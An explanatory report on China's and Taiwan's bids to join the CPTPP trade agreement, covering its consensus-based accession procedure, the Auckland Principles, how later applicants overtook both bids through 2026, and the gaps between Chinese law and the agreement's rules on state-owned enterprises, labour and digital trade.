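# China's and Taiwan's bids to join the CPTPP trade agreement

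## What is the CPTPP, and how does a new member join?

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement among twelve economies: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Together they produce about 14 per cent of the world's output. China applied to join in September 2021, and Taiwan applied six days later. More than five years on, the members have not opened negotiations with either, though they have with several governments that applied later.

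On paper, the CPTPP is open to any economy that meets its standard. China's and Taiwan's long wait raises the question of whether a promise to admit whoever qualifies settles who gets in, or whether the existing members still choose. A group of states that built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) together and admitted newcomers by published standards would face the same question. For the CPTPP, much of the answer depends on the details of the rules and on who applies them at each step.

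### From four members to twelve

The CPTPP grew out of the P4, a trade agreement that Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore concluded in 2005. Larger economies later joined talks to build on it. In the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *A New Approach to Managing CPTPP Accessions*, Deborah Elms, head of trade policy at the Hinrich Foundation in Singapore, traces the growth from three participating countries to four, then seven, nine, eleven and twelve. In those years newcomers joined by custom, without a written procedure. A newcomer met the existing participants to settle bilateral disputes and agreed not to reopen finished text. The participants then decided together whether to admit the newcomer. Developing countries could get extra time to meet some obligations, but they had to follow the same rules.

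Twelve governments, including the United States, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in Auckland in February 2016. It never took effect because Donald Trump withdrew the United States as soon as he took office in 2017, according to the Selangor Journal. Article 30.5 of the agreement, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, required ratification by at least six signatories that together had 85 per cent of the group's 2013 GDP, and no combination without the United States came close to that share.

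The other eleven countries kept most of the text but dropped the GDP test, so ratification by any six of them was enough to bring the agreement into force. They signed the CPTPP in Santiago on 8 March 2018, and it entered into force on 30 December 2018 for Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore. Vietnam followed two weeks later, Peru in 2021, Malaysia in 2022, and Chile and Brunei in 2023, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. The United Kingdom, the first new country to join, became the twelfth member in December 2024.

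CPTPP members remove nearly all tariffs on each other's goods. According to Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)*, most Canadian industrial exports to the other members became duty-free immediately, and most of the remaining tariffs end within ten years. But most of the agreement's thirty chapters concern what governments do inside their own borders. They include rules on foreign investors and service firms, public contracts, patents and copyright, data flows, labour rights, the environment, corruption, and state-owned enterprises (companies that a government owns or controls and that trade commercially). The eleven original members also suspended 22 TPP provisions, many of them on patents and copyright, which they can revive by agreement. An applicant has to be ready to change a good deal of domestic law as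 well as its tariffs.

### What the treaty promises an applicant

Under Article 5 of the CPTPP, "any State or separate customs territory may accede to this Agreement" on terms agreed between the members and the newcomer. A separate customs territory runs its own trade policy and can join trade agreements without other governments recognising it as a state. The quotation comes from the World Trade Institute's copy of the treaty, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018), whose preamble also welcomes such accessions.

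Article 5 sets no standard that an applicant could use to show it qualifies. Entry depends on terms "as may be agreed", and the members are free not to agree. A footnote to Article 1 adds that nothing in the agreement gives any rights to a non-member, so an applicant that thinks the members have treated it unfairly has no claim under the treaty.

The TPP's own, longer accession article, Article 30.4, is not part of the CPTPP. Article 1 of the CPTPP incorporates the TPP's provisions with four named exceptions, the first of which is Article 30.4. Published accounts differ on this point, and Elms's article for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada treats Article 30.4 as part of the final CPTPP text.

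Article 30.4 of the original TPP would have been somewhat more favourable to China and Taiwan. It opened the TPP to any member of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies, that was prepared to comply with the obligations. Both applicants belong to APEC, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. If an APEC member asked to join, the article provided that the TPP's governing body "shall" establish a working group to negotiate with it. Applicants from outside APEC first needed the members' agreement. The CPTPP does not require its governing body to establish a working group for any applicant.

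The loss is limited, though, because one member could also have blocked a working group under the TPP. Global Affairs Canada's text shows that the decision to set one up counted only if every member agreed, or if any member that had not agreed at the meeting sent no written objection within seven days. A member that objected would have been opposing a step that the rules obliged the governing body to take.

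Decisions on new members now fall under the agreement's general rule on decisions, Article 27.3, which appears in *Administrative and Institutional Provisions*, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). The members' ministers or senior officials meet as the Commission, the agreement's decision-making body, which decides by consensus. This means that a decision passes if no member present objects. Nobody has to vote in favour, and a member that stays away cannot block a decision. Any member present, whether Japan or Brunei, can stop a decision by objecting, and Article 27.3 does not require it to give a reason. The members could adopt a different voting rule, but a footnote requires consensus for that too.

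Outsiders may not learn who objected. Under the CPTPP Commission's *Rules of Procedure* (2019), the Commission publishes its decisions unless the members agree otherwise, but when one member blocks a proposal, there may be no decision to publish. The chair also issues a report of each meeting, but the Commission must first adopt it by consensus, as with all its decisions, so an objector can probably keep its name out of the report.

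### From request to entry

The members wrote down a procedure within three weeks of the agreement's entry into force, in the CPTPP Commission's *Decision by the Commission* (2019) of 19 January. David Parker, then New Zealand's trade minister, welcomed it in a statement on Scoop: those willing to meet the agreement's high standards and objectives could now join over time. Parker did not expect formal applications soon. The steps, in order, are these:

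| Step | What happens | Can one member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal talks | The applicant sounds out all the members before it applies. | No |
| Formal request | The applicant notifies New Zealand, the treaty's depositary (keeper of its official papers), which passes the request on. | No |
| Decision to start | The Commission decides whether to begin and, if so, sets up an accession working group. | **Yes**, by objecting |
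| Choice of chair | The members, all of which sit on the working group, appoint its chair by consensus. | **Yes**, by objecting |
| First meeting | The applicant shows what it has done to comply and which laws it still has to change. | No |
| Offers | Within 30 days of the first meeting the applicant submits its market access offers. The members put forward their own commitments if those offers meet the benchmarks. | Probably: the 2019 decision does not name a judge, but working groups act by consensus |
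| Report | After the negotiations the working group reports to the Commission on the terms of entry. | **Yes**, by objecting |
| Approval | The Commission approves the terms and invites the applicant, which has six months (extendable) to accept. | **Yes**, by objecting |
| Ratification | The applicant completes its legal changes and deposits its acceptance. Each member completes its own legal procedures. | **Yes**, by not ratifying, unless the Commission makes another arrangement |
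| Entry | The applicant becomes a member 60 days after the last of these formalities. | No |

Ratification is the weakest of these vetoes, because the Commission can work around a slow parliament. Under the United Kingdom's accession protocol, all the members had 15 months to ratify, according to MFAT. After that, ratification by the United Kingdom and any six members was enough to bring the protocol into force among those that had ratified, though every member had to accept this workaround first. Canada ratified only in July 2026, about a year and a half after the United Kingdom had become a member, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A government that ratifies late mainly delays its own trade with the new member.

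A member can block the report or the final terms, but doing so is awkward. By then the members have negotiated for a long time (about two years in the British case), and the objector would have to explain to its partners what is wrong with terms its own officials helped write.

It is much easier for a member to object at the start, when nobody has negotiated anything and the applicant has made no offers that the member would have to call inadequate. Under paragraph 2.4 of the CPTPP Commission's decision, if the Commission cannot reach consensus on starting the accession process, the applicant may continue consulting the members, and the Commission may return to the question later. Consultations before a working group exists do not count as negotiations. The paragraph sets no date for returning to the request, requires no reasons, and does not provide for a refusal, so a request that a single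 member opposes can stay pending until the applicant withdraws it.

The 2019 decision might have limited this by requiring the Commission to decide whether to start the accession process "within a reasonable period of time" after the request. But Elms points out in an Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada article that the meaning of the phrase is unclear, and that some applicants had already waited years. Some of the delay arises because the CPTPP has had no permanent secretariat, so every member has to find its own negotiators, travel money and time for each new applicant. The members did not agree to set up a temporary support office, in Japan, until November 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell a shortage of staff from a quiet veto, at least until the members start taking applicants out of order.

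### The two benchmarks

The "high standards" that ministers like to invoke take their most definite form at the end of the 2019 decision, as two benchmarks.

- **Rules:** the applicant must demonstrate the means by which it will comply with all of the agreement's existing rules.
- **Market access:** the applicant must undertake to make offers of the highest standard. A market access offer lists the tariffs it will cut and the services, investment and public contracts it will open; the benchmark also covers state-owned enterprises and the temporary entry of business people.

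The requirement to meet existing rules leaves an applicant little to bargain over, since the agreement's text is not open to negotiation. The applicant must show how it will comply, but at the first meeting it may list laws that it has yet to change. In November 2025 the members decided to negotiate updates to the rules on electronic commerce, services, customs and other subjects, according to the UK government's *CPTPP joint ministerial statement* (2025). If "existing rules" means those in force when an applicant negotiates, a long wait could leave it facing a harder test than the one in place when it applied.

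Market access leaves more room for argument. An applicant's offers must be "commercially-meaningful" for each member, in a "well-balanced outcome". The 2019 decision gives some guidance on how far the offers should go by pointing to the original signatories' comprehensive commitments on tariffs and other barriers. But each member can still question whether the deal gives its own exporters enough, and two reasonable governments could disagree about the same offer, so meeting the standard is partly a matter of negotiation.

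Members apply both benchmarks at the working group stage, as Costa Rica's case shows. The Australian Trade Minister's *Joint ministerial statement on Costa Rica accession process to the CPTPP* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the working group confirmed how Costa Rica would comply with the existing rules and that its offers were commercially meaningful and of the highest standard. The members could hardly have reached those findings earlier, because under the 2019 procedure the offers are due only after the group has met.

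### The three Auckland Principles

The 2019 decision sets tests for what an applicant must achieve in a working group, but none for whether it should get one. The members gradually added those tests through the joint statements their ministers issue after meetings.

In July 2023 the ministers met in Auckland, approved the British terms, and noted six further requests. The CPTPP was open, they declared, to economies ready to meet its high standards and with a demonstrated pattern of complying with their trade commitments. The Government of Canada's *Joint Ministerial Statement on the Occasion of the Seventh Commission Meeting* (2023) also records that the members were gathering information on whether the applicants fitted that description. In San Francisco that November the ministers repeated the two criteria and added a reminder that decisions depend on consensus, as the Australian Trade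 Minister's *CPTPP Joint Ministerial Statement* (2023) shows. By their meeting in Arequipa, Peru, in May 2024 they were calling the set the Auckland Principles. In DFAT's *CPTPP Joint Ministerial Statement* (2024) the three are:

- preparedness to meet the agreement's high standards;
- a demonstrated pattern of complying with trade commitments;
- recognition that decisions depend on the consensus of the members.

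The Principles only partly overlap with the benchmarks. To assess preparedness, the members judge whether an applicant is likely to meet the rules benchmark before they have seen any offers. The Principles also cover the applicant's record of keeping commitments under other trade agreements, which the benchmarks leave out because they concern only its future conduct. The consensus principle requires an applicant to recognise that the members decide by consensus, which any applicant can do and which doesn't protect it from an objection.

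Elms is unimpressed by the accession principles, which her Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada article calls the "Wellington Principles". She argues that every applicant will say it is ready, and that what counts as a good record is a matter of opinion. A strict review of records might also embarrass the members, who have missed some of the CPTPP's own deadlines. Her version of the consensus principle goes further than the ministers' official text. It says an applicant should be *likely to achieve* consensus, which turns the principle into a forecast of how the members will act.

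Her best argument is that members can assess an applicant properly only after the two sides have exchanged tariff schedules and lists of exceptions, which now happens inside the working group. Under the Principles, members are therefore asked to judge an applicant before the best evidence exists. Elms would admit every applicant that had completed an application form to a common "Dialogue Group". The Commission would then promote applicants from the group as the talks showed what they could deliver.

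At a meeting in Melbourne in November 2025, the members named four applicants as in line with the Auckland Principles: Uruguay, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia. According to the UK government's text, they decided to start with Uruguay and take up the others in 2026 "if appropriate", and they stressed that starting a process does not guarantee membership. In June 2026 they opened "preparatory discussions" with the other three, a step that is not in the 2019 decision. DFAT's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Expansion, Implementation, and Cooperation* (2026) says these discussions neither guaranteed nor ruled out a working group. All three applicants got a working group on 27 November 2026, when the Commission met in Hanoi. Britain will chair the Philippine group, according to Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026).

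The members now use the Principles to decide which applicants reach the stage where the benchmarks apply, but they have avoided binding themselves to them. When the ministers began gathering information on the applicants in 2023, they said that doing so would not prejudge any decision, including a decision to start an accession process. An applicant could do well in that exercise and still have no claim to a working group. The Melbourne statement named the four applicants that passed and left room to discuss other requests, but it contains no finding on China or Taiwan.

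## Why did China and Taiwan apply, and what has happened to their applications?

The TPP was a strange agreement for China to want to join, because Barack Obama had promoted it to Americans in 2015 partly as a way to stop China from writing the rules of the global economy. After the United States left, Chinese leaders warmed to the successor agreement, the CPTPP. Li Keqiang, then premier, told reporters in May 2020 that China had a positive and open attitude towards it. On 20 November 2020 Xi Jinping told the other APEC leaders that China would favourably consider joining.

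Ten months later, on 16 September 2021, China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, sent the formal request to New Zealand. The day before, Australia, Britain and the United States had announced AUKUS, a defence pact meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and many commentators took the application as China's reply. China's foreign ministry denied any link. The denial is mostly believable, since Xi had announced his interest long before and a government doesn't prepare such a request in a day, but officials may still have chosen the date with AUKUS in mind.

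### China's reasons

Economists have mostly based their arguments on market access. In a 2019 paper for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, Peter Petri and Michael Plummer urged China to join. They estimated that Chinese membership would raise the agreement's yearly gain to world income from $147 billion to $632 billion. Much of the increase comes from the size of China's economy, and they assumed that China would comply with the agreement.

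Tariffs alone don't explain the bid very well, though, because China already had trade agreements with most of the members. It had bilateral agreements with Australia, Chile, New Zealand, Peru and Singapore, and one with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that covered Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a looser Asian trade agreement that China had signed five days before Xi's statement, included Japan. Of the eleven CPTPP members in 2021, only Canada and Mexico had not signed a trade agreement with China. Joining would have deepened China's access to the other nine markets, but it already had much of the access that newcomers usually join to get.

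American analysts tended to stress **influence over the rules**. Jeffrey Schott, also of the Peterson Institute, argued within days of the filing that the bid put pressure on President Joe Biden, since Biden had shown no sign of returning the United States to the agreement. As a member, China could have blocked any change to the rules and the entry of any newcomer, including the United States if a later president wanted to return. It couldn't have rewritten the existing text as an applicant, because applicants must accept it as it stands.

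In China, the case for joining was often about reform. Among its best-known advocates is Wang Huiyao, founder of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. Advocates often compare the CPTPP with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001. Zhu Rongji, then premier, used China's promises to other countries to push through changes that ministries and state-owned enterprises were resisting. The CPTPP's rules reach further into domestic policy, so a leader could in principle use them the same way. It is much less clear whether Xi Jinping wants to, since he has generally strengthened the state sector that Zhu was trying to shrink.

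Officials in Taipei worry most about a fourth motive, **keeping Taiwan out**. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has publicly opposed its membership, and Taiwanese officials fear that their own bid will fail if China's succeeds, as Teng reported in *Taiwan expresses regret after CPTPP does not address its accession* (2025) for Taiwan's Central News Agency.

It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, and Chinese leaders may not have agreed among themselves. China gets better market access and a say over the rules only if it joins, but the reformers can get a little of what they want earlier if ministries start changing rules in preparation. A pending application might be enough to hold Taiwan back, because members that would rather not choose between the two can leave both waiting. Beijing can also keep its application pending with little effort, because the CPTPP has no procedure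 for rejecting it.

### Taiwan's reasons

Taiwan has a more ordinary reason to join, which is that it has few trade agreements. Most governments recognise Beijing rather than Taipei and have been unwilling to annoy Beijing by signing one with Taiwan. When Taiwan applied, the only CPTPP members that had one were New Zealand and Singapore, and both agreements dated from 2013, when relations across the Taiwan Strait were unusually good. Taiwan is also outside RCEP, so Taiwanese makers of machine tools or plastics often pay tariffs that Japanese and South Korean competitors avoid.

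Joining the CPTPP would save Taiwan less in tariffs than its trade with members suggests. Its government put the members' share of Taiwanese trade at about 24 per cent in 2021, but much of that trade is in chips and other electronics, which a separate WTO agreement already frees from duty. For the electronics industry, membership would matter more because it would guarantee fair treatment and give Taiwan a say in changes to the rules.

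Taiwan also wanted to depend less on China, which together with Hong Kong bought about 42 per cent of its exports in 2021. Chinese customs stopped imports of Taiwanese pineapples in March 2021, and of wax apples and sugar apples on 20 September, two days before Taiwan applied to the CPTPP. China said it had found pests. In 2024 it cancelled the tariff cuts it had granted on 134 Taiwanese products under a 2010 agreement between the two sides.

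This argument has weakened somewhat. China's share of Taiwan's exports fell below a third in 2024, largely because American companies were buying so many Taiwanese servers for AI. Taiwan now depends heavily on the American market instead, which is an uncomfortable position while Trump is raising tariffs. AsiaOne's *Pacific trade bloc, ASEAN meet in Vietnam* (2026) reports new tariffs on 14 countries, announced hours before the CPTPP ministers met in Hanoi in November 2026.

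The most urgent reason to apply in 2021 was the order of entry. John Deng, then Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, warned the day after Taiwan filed that its bid would be at considerable risk if China got in first. Under the rules, China could have blocked Taiwan at almost every stage once it was a member. Taiwan could do the same to China if it entered first, which is presumably one reason Beijing would not want that. Applying six days after China did not in itself harm Taiwan's bid, because CPTPP rules do not require members to take applicants in order.

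By 2026 Taiwanese diplomats were making a broader case. That September Joanne Ou, Taiwan's representative in New Zealand, argued that like-minded democracies should strengthen their economic ties because of geopolitical turmoil, economic coercion (trade restrictions used to change another government's policy) and fragile supply chains. She added that Taiwan could meet the CPTPP's conditions and would make the region's supply chains safer (高, *歐江安：台灣具備加入CPTPP的能力、能為印太建構更安全供應鏈*, 2026). This argument may well persuade some members, but it is slightly at odds with Taipei's complaint that politics is holding up its application, because Ou was offering members political reasons to approve it.

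### How each responded to the other's bid

Taiwan applied on 22 September 2021 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the name it uses in the WTO. The name does not describe Taiwan as a state, and the CPTPP is open to separate customs territories.

The next day, Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, nevertheless said that China firmly opposed Taiwan's entry into any official agreement or organisation. On the same day, Taiwan's defence ministry counted 24 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence zone, the area in which it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. Such flights were already common, so these may have had nothing to do with trade.

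Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that China was not a member and had no right to comment on the bid. It added that people around the world doubted whether China's trade system could meet the CPTPP's standards.

Taipei's objection is about Chinese policy, and China could in principle answer it by changing its laws and keeping its promises. Beijing's objection is about Taiwan's status, so it would stand even if Taiwan cut every tariff to zero. If the members give weight to Beijing's view, Taiwan cannot overcome it by preparing to meet the benchmarks.

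### Waiting behind Britain, 2021 to 2024

For the first couple of years, the members had a reasonable excuse for not acting on either application: they generally wanted to finish with Britain before taking on anyone else. Britain had applied in February 2021 and got its working group that June. Ecuador, Costa Rica, Uruguay and Ukraine all applied during the British talks and had to wait as well.

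In the meantime, China continued to say that it wanted to join. Xi told the APEC leaders in Bangkok in November 2022 that China would keep working towards membership. In June 2023 Wang Shouwen, a vice minister of commerce, said that China was willing and able to join.

The excuse became less convincing in July 2023, when ministers meeting in Auckland approved Britain's terms but gave none of the six other applicants, including China and Taiwan, a working group. Their San Francisco meeting that November moved neither bid forward. The CPTPP's *Joint ministerial statement in Arequipa, 18 May 2024* (2024) listed accessions as one of the year's three priorities, but there was still no working group for any applicant. Up to this point, China and Taiwan could complain that the members were slow, but no other applicant had overtaken them since they applied.

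That changed in Vancouver in November 2024, when the members opened an accession process with Costa Rica, which had applied in August 2022, eleven months after China and Taiwan. A shortage of negotiators could explain why the members took only one applicant, but not why they passed over China and Taiwan. An innocent explanation is that a small economy with few state-owned enterprises is much less work than China, though this fits Taiwan less well. In any case, the members had now shown that they would not necessarily take applications in the order they received them.

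### Passed over, 2025 and 2026

Australia took the chair in 2025 with three new priorities. The CPTPP's *Joint ministerial statement, 16 May 2025* (2025) lists them as deeper integration, smoother trade and a wider spread of the benefits. Admitting new members was no longer a separate priority, though ministers later dealt with it under deeper integration.

In Melbourne on 21 November 2025, CPTPP ministers named the four applicants that were in line with the Auckland Principles. The *Joint Ministerial Statement on the occasion of the Ninth Commission Meeting* (2025) does not mention China or Taiwan in its account of new members. The ministers had rejected neither, but their list suggested that they did not consider the other applicants to be in line with the Principles. Before the Melbourne meeting, an applicant without a working group could suppose that the members had not yet got round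 to its application.

Two other passages of the Melbourne statement probably made Chinese officials uncomfortable. The ministers said economic coercion was inconsistent with the agreement's high standards and with the "expectations of the CPTPP membership". They also raised the risks from market-distorting practices, a phrase trade officials often use for heavy state subsidies. They named no country in either passage. Both could obviously apply to China, which restricted imports of Australian wine and barley in 2020, but by late 2025 some ministers may also have been thinking of American tariffs.

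Taipei protested the same day. According to Teng, the foreign ministry said that the Commission had "once again failed to fairly process Taiwan's application" and blamed its "succumbing to political pressure". The ministry did not say who had applied the pressure. Beijing is the likely source, but it has no seat on the Commission, so it could have acted only through a member that gave in. Taipei may not have known which member that was, or may have preferred not to antagonize a government whose consent it needs. The ministry also promised to keep trying to win the members over, and pointed to the trade and investment agreements it had already signed with several of them, including Singapore, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

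When the Commission met online on 26 June 2026, the ministers moved the three remaining economies on the Melbourne list into preparatory discussions. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *CPTPP Opens Preparatory Accession Talks with the Philippines, Indonesia and the UAE* (2026) describes these as the first of their kind. The CPTPP's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Expansion, Implementation, and Cooperation* (2026) reserves the new step for "those selected economies". The ministers again left out China and Taiwan, the two applicants that had waited longest.

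That November, Michael Reilly, who represented Britain in Taipei from 2005 to 2009, offered one explanation. He argued that members won't spend political effort on Taiwan unless someone convinces them that the benefits far outweigh the drawbacks, which include the risk of economic coercion by Beijing. They have more pressing business, and their trade with Taiwan isn't big enough to make the risk look worthwhile. Newtalk reported his remarks in *台灣申入CPTPP 專家：爭取海外支持也需確保國內共識* (2026). If Reilly is right, part of Taiwan's problem is that no member cares enough to push its application, even if none is hostile to Taiwan.

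Reilly also thought that a stronger consensus at home would help Taiwan by giving its companies' foreign partners more reason to lobby their own governments. Members may wonder whether Taiwan's interest would survive a change of government or a public backlash. They had just seen Costa Rica withdraw its application at the end of October 2026, after finishing its negotiations and shortly before it was due to sign, partly because of fierce opposition from its farmers, as Newtalk reports.

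China had the diplomatic advantage of hosting APEC in 2026, with a leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Three CPTPP members praised China's work as host in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by Australia, Canada and New Zealand* (2026), issued the day after the summit. The praise was a courtesy to the host and does not indicate support for China's CPTPP bid.

Taiwan's government made its case to the foreign press during the same weeks. On 25 November the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* reported on a meeting between foreign journalists and Chen Ming-chi, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister. According to 三立新聞網's *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP！日學者：台灣充分滿足各項條件*, the report attributed the lack of progress to political resistance arising from the "China factor" rather than any shortfall in Taiwan's ability to meet the standards. A Japanese scholar agreed that Taiwan fully satisfied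 the conditions. In its headline, which 胡 quotes in *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP 陳明祺：台灣能做出貢獻* (2026), the newspaper directly blamed China for keeping Taiwan out of a "free trade safe haven".

Two days later, in Hanoi, the members set up working groups for the three applicants in preparatory discussions. One of the three, Indonesia, had applied in September 2024, three years after Taiwan. The members also resolved to finish Uruguay's negotiations soon. Tuoi Tre News's list of the decisions includes no working group for China or Taiwan. Canada's trade minister, Maninder Sidhu, spoke afterwards of growing the bloc with "new partners who meet its high standards" (Global Affairs Canada, *Minister Sidhu advances Canada’s trade diversification and expands opportunities for Canadian businesses*, 2026).

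In Hanoi, the ministers also created what Tuoi Tre News calls a cooperation platform on economic coercion, which could eventually affect both bids. If it gave members some confidence that the others would help them withstand Chinese retaliation, it would reduce the risk that Reilly thinks deters them from acting on Taiwan's bid. Members might also use it to share information about China's conduct, which would hurt China's bid. Much depends on whether the platform does more than host discussions.

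The members also plan to largely finish updating the agreement's rules by mid-2027, according to Báo Chính phủ's *CPTPP sẽ đàm phán về việc gia nhập* (2026). China and Taiwan have no part in those negotiations.

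## Could China meet the agreement's rules?

China does not meet the CPTPP's rules today, and even Chinese scholars who favour joining generally admit it. But an applicant can change its laws while it negotiates, so a lot depends on how big each gap is, whether one of the agreement's many exceptions would cover it, and whether the members would believe China's promises to close the rest.

China falls furthest short of the agreement's rules on state-owned enterprises and trade unions. It is closer to meeting the rules on digital trade and public contracts than its reputation suggests, mostly because those rules leave a lot out.

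### State-owned enterprises

The United States led the design of the TPP partly to counter elements of China's state-dominated economy, according to the Lowy Institute's *Can the China model be accommodated in the CPTPP?*. Chapter 17 nevertheless lets a government own as many companies as it likes. It applies to companies that mainly do business for profit and in which the government directly holds more than half the shares, controls more than half the votes or can appoint most of the board. The text published by Global Affairs Canada contains three main duties:

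- **Commercial conduct (Article 17.4):** a state-owned enterprise must buy and sell as a private company would, without discriminating against other members' firms.
- **Subsidies (Article 17.6):** a government may not harm another member's interests through "non-commercial assistance" to its state-owned enterprises. This includes grants, cheap loans and capital on terms that no private investor would offer.
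- **Disclosure (Article 17.10):** each member must list its state-owned enterprises and, when another member asks, explain who owns them and what help they get.

Smaller companies are exempt. The duties do not apply to a company whose commercial revenue was below 200 million Special Drawing Rights in any of the past three years. (The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit, worth about $1.40, and the threshold rises with inflation.)

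China has a better case on commercial conduct than most commentators acknowledge. Caixin Global's *If China Is to Join the CPTPP* (2020) points out that when China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised that state-owned and state-invested companies would buy and sell based on commercial considerations. Gao and Zhou (2022) argue in *Emerging Approaches to Regulating State-Owned Enterprises* that the CPTPP's rules in this area add little to the WTO's, and are less rigorous than the extra obligations China accepted to join the WTO.

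That argument is much less convincing for subsidies. Under WTO law, help counts as a subsidy only if it comes from a government or a "public body", and WTO judges have held that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. A complainant has to show that the company exercises governmental authority. Ma (2026), in *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP*, explains that Chapter 17 drops this requirement and treats state-owned enterprises as possible givers of subsidies as well as receivers. A cheap loan from a state-owned bank to a state-owned steelmaker can therefore count even if the bank has no governmental authority.

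This matters a great deal in China, where the largest banks belong to the state and lend heavily to other state companies. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that China's support for favoured industries costs about 4 per cent of GDP a year, though their figure includes help to private companies.

Article 17.6 forbids non-commercial assistance to state-owned enterprises only when it harms another member, so CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, slightly overstated the rule when it concluded that China would have to abandon such assistance. The article also treats services that a state company supplies within its own country as harmless, so China could keep subsidising its domestic railways and telephone networks. Chapter 17 does not cover help to private companies, which leaves out many of the Chinese electric car and battery makers that other governments complain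 about.

Disclosure might be harder to secure than the rules suggest. China would have to tell other members, on request, the interest rates, amounts and recipients of its support programmes. But under DFAT's *Exceptions and General Provisions*, a member may withhold information if releasing it would break its own law, damage the public interest or, in the member's own judgement, harm its essential security. China's secrecy laws are broad, and it widened them in 2024. A member that kept using these exceptions would comply with the text but defeat much of its purpose.

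### How a complaint would work

Suppose China has joined. Its central government owns 60 per cent of a steel pipe maker with revenue of $2 billion a year. A state-owned bank lends the company $400 million at 2 per cent interest, when a commercial lender would charge 5 per cent. The company uses the $12 million it saves each year to cut prices by 10 per cent on the $120 million of pipe it sells in Australia. Over two years, its share of the Australian market rises from 10 to 25 per cent, mostly at the expense of Japanese pipe makers.

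Japan could bring a case, in roughly these steps:

1. **Coverage.** The Chinese government directly owns more than half of the company, and its revenue is far above the threshold.
2. **Assistance.** The loan is cheaper than anything the company could get commercially. Japan would also have to tie the loan to state ownership, for instance by showing that state companies get a disproportionate share of such loans.
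3. **Harm.** A significant rise in market share counts as displacing Japanese goods if the trend is clear over a period that is normally at least a year. Significant price undercutting counts too. But the loan has to be the cause, and China could reply that its pipe makers are simply more efficient.
4. **Evidence.** Japan could ask for details of the lending programme before starting a case. Once a panel exists, each side can put written questions to the other, and the panel should assume the worst of a government that refuses to cooperate.
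5. **Remedy.** If Japan won and China did not put things right, Japan could eventually withdraw trade benefits of similar value.

Australia's own pipe makers would probably take a different route and ask their government for anti-subsidy duties, which WTO rules already allow.

The result changes if a Chinese province owns the company. Most of the original members, including Vietnam, negotiated exceptions for companies that belong to provinces, states or cities. With Vietnam's exception, China would still be liable for the harm the company's subsidised pipes did in Australia. But it would have no duty to list the company or answer Japan's early questions, so Japan would have to start a dispute with much weaker evidence. Provinces and cities own most of China's state companies, including big exporters such as the Shanghai carmaker SAIC, so other members would have good reason to refuse China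 the same exception.

### Labour

Article 19.3 requires each member to protect four rights in law and in practice: freedom of association and collective bargaining, freedom from forced labour, the abolition of child labour, and freedom from discrimination at work. Each member must also have laws on minimum wages, hours and safety, but can set its own standards for them.

Chinese law allows only one trade union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. Companies do sign collective agreements, but the union that negotiates them is not independent, and the authorities have detained people who tried to organise on their own. This gap is probably the hardest to close because independent unions would end the Party's monopoly on organising workers, whereas a subsidy rule would cost the government money and reduce its control over industry.

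China has moved further on forced labour, at least in law. In August 2022 it ratified the International Labour Organization's (ILO) two main conventions on the subject, and both took effect for China a year later. The dispute is now about practice, mainly in Xinjiang, the western region where researchers and several governments say officials pressure Uyghurs and other minorities into factory and farm work. China denies this. In February 2022 the ILO's committee of experts expressed deep concern about China's employment policies there.

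Two footnotes make the labour chapter weaker than it first appears. One of them, in the Fujian Department of Commerce's bilingual text *Labour* (2021), limits the duty on labour rights to the ILO's 1998 declaration of principles. China has not ratified the ILO conventions on freedom of association and collective bargaining, but failing to ratify is not in itself a breach, and some CPTPP members have not ratified them either.

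The other footnote requires a complainant to prove that the failure affected trade or investment between members, which is an obstacle. The United States lost a labour case against Guatemala in 2017, under a different trade agreement with similar wording, largely because it could not show that abuses had given particular employers a competitive advantage.

But these footnotes would mostly protect China from complaints after it had joined. To join, it must convince every member government that it will comply, and any of them could remain unconvinced despite the footnotes.

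### Digital trade

Three rules in Chapter 14 (*Electronic Commerce*) conflict, or seem to conflict, with Chinese law. The chapter's full text is on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal.

Article 14.11 requires members to let companies send data abroad for their business. China requires a government security review before a company exports "important data" or the personal information of more than a million people. It relaxed these rules in March 2024, so companies that export ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year no longer need a review or an approved contract. But the definition of "important data" is still vague, so companies can't always tell whether they need permission.

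Article 14.13 of the CPTPP bars members from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business. Chinese law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as banks and power companies, to keep personal and important data in China. The CPTPP deals with financial firms separately, which removes only part of the conflict.

Article 14.17 forbids members to demand a program's source code (its human-readable instructions) before allowing the program to be sold. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. China is already close to this standard. Its trial rules of June 2023 for several free trade zones repeat the ban and this exclusion almost word for word.

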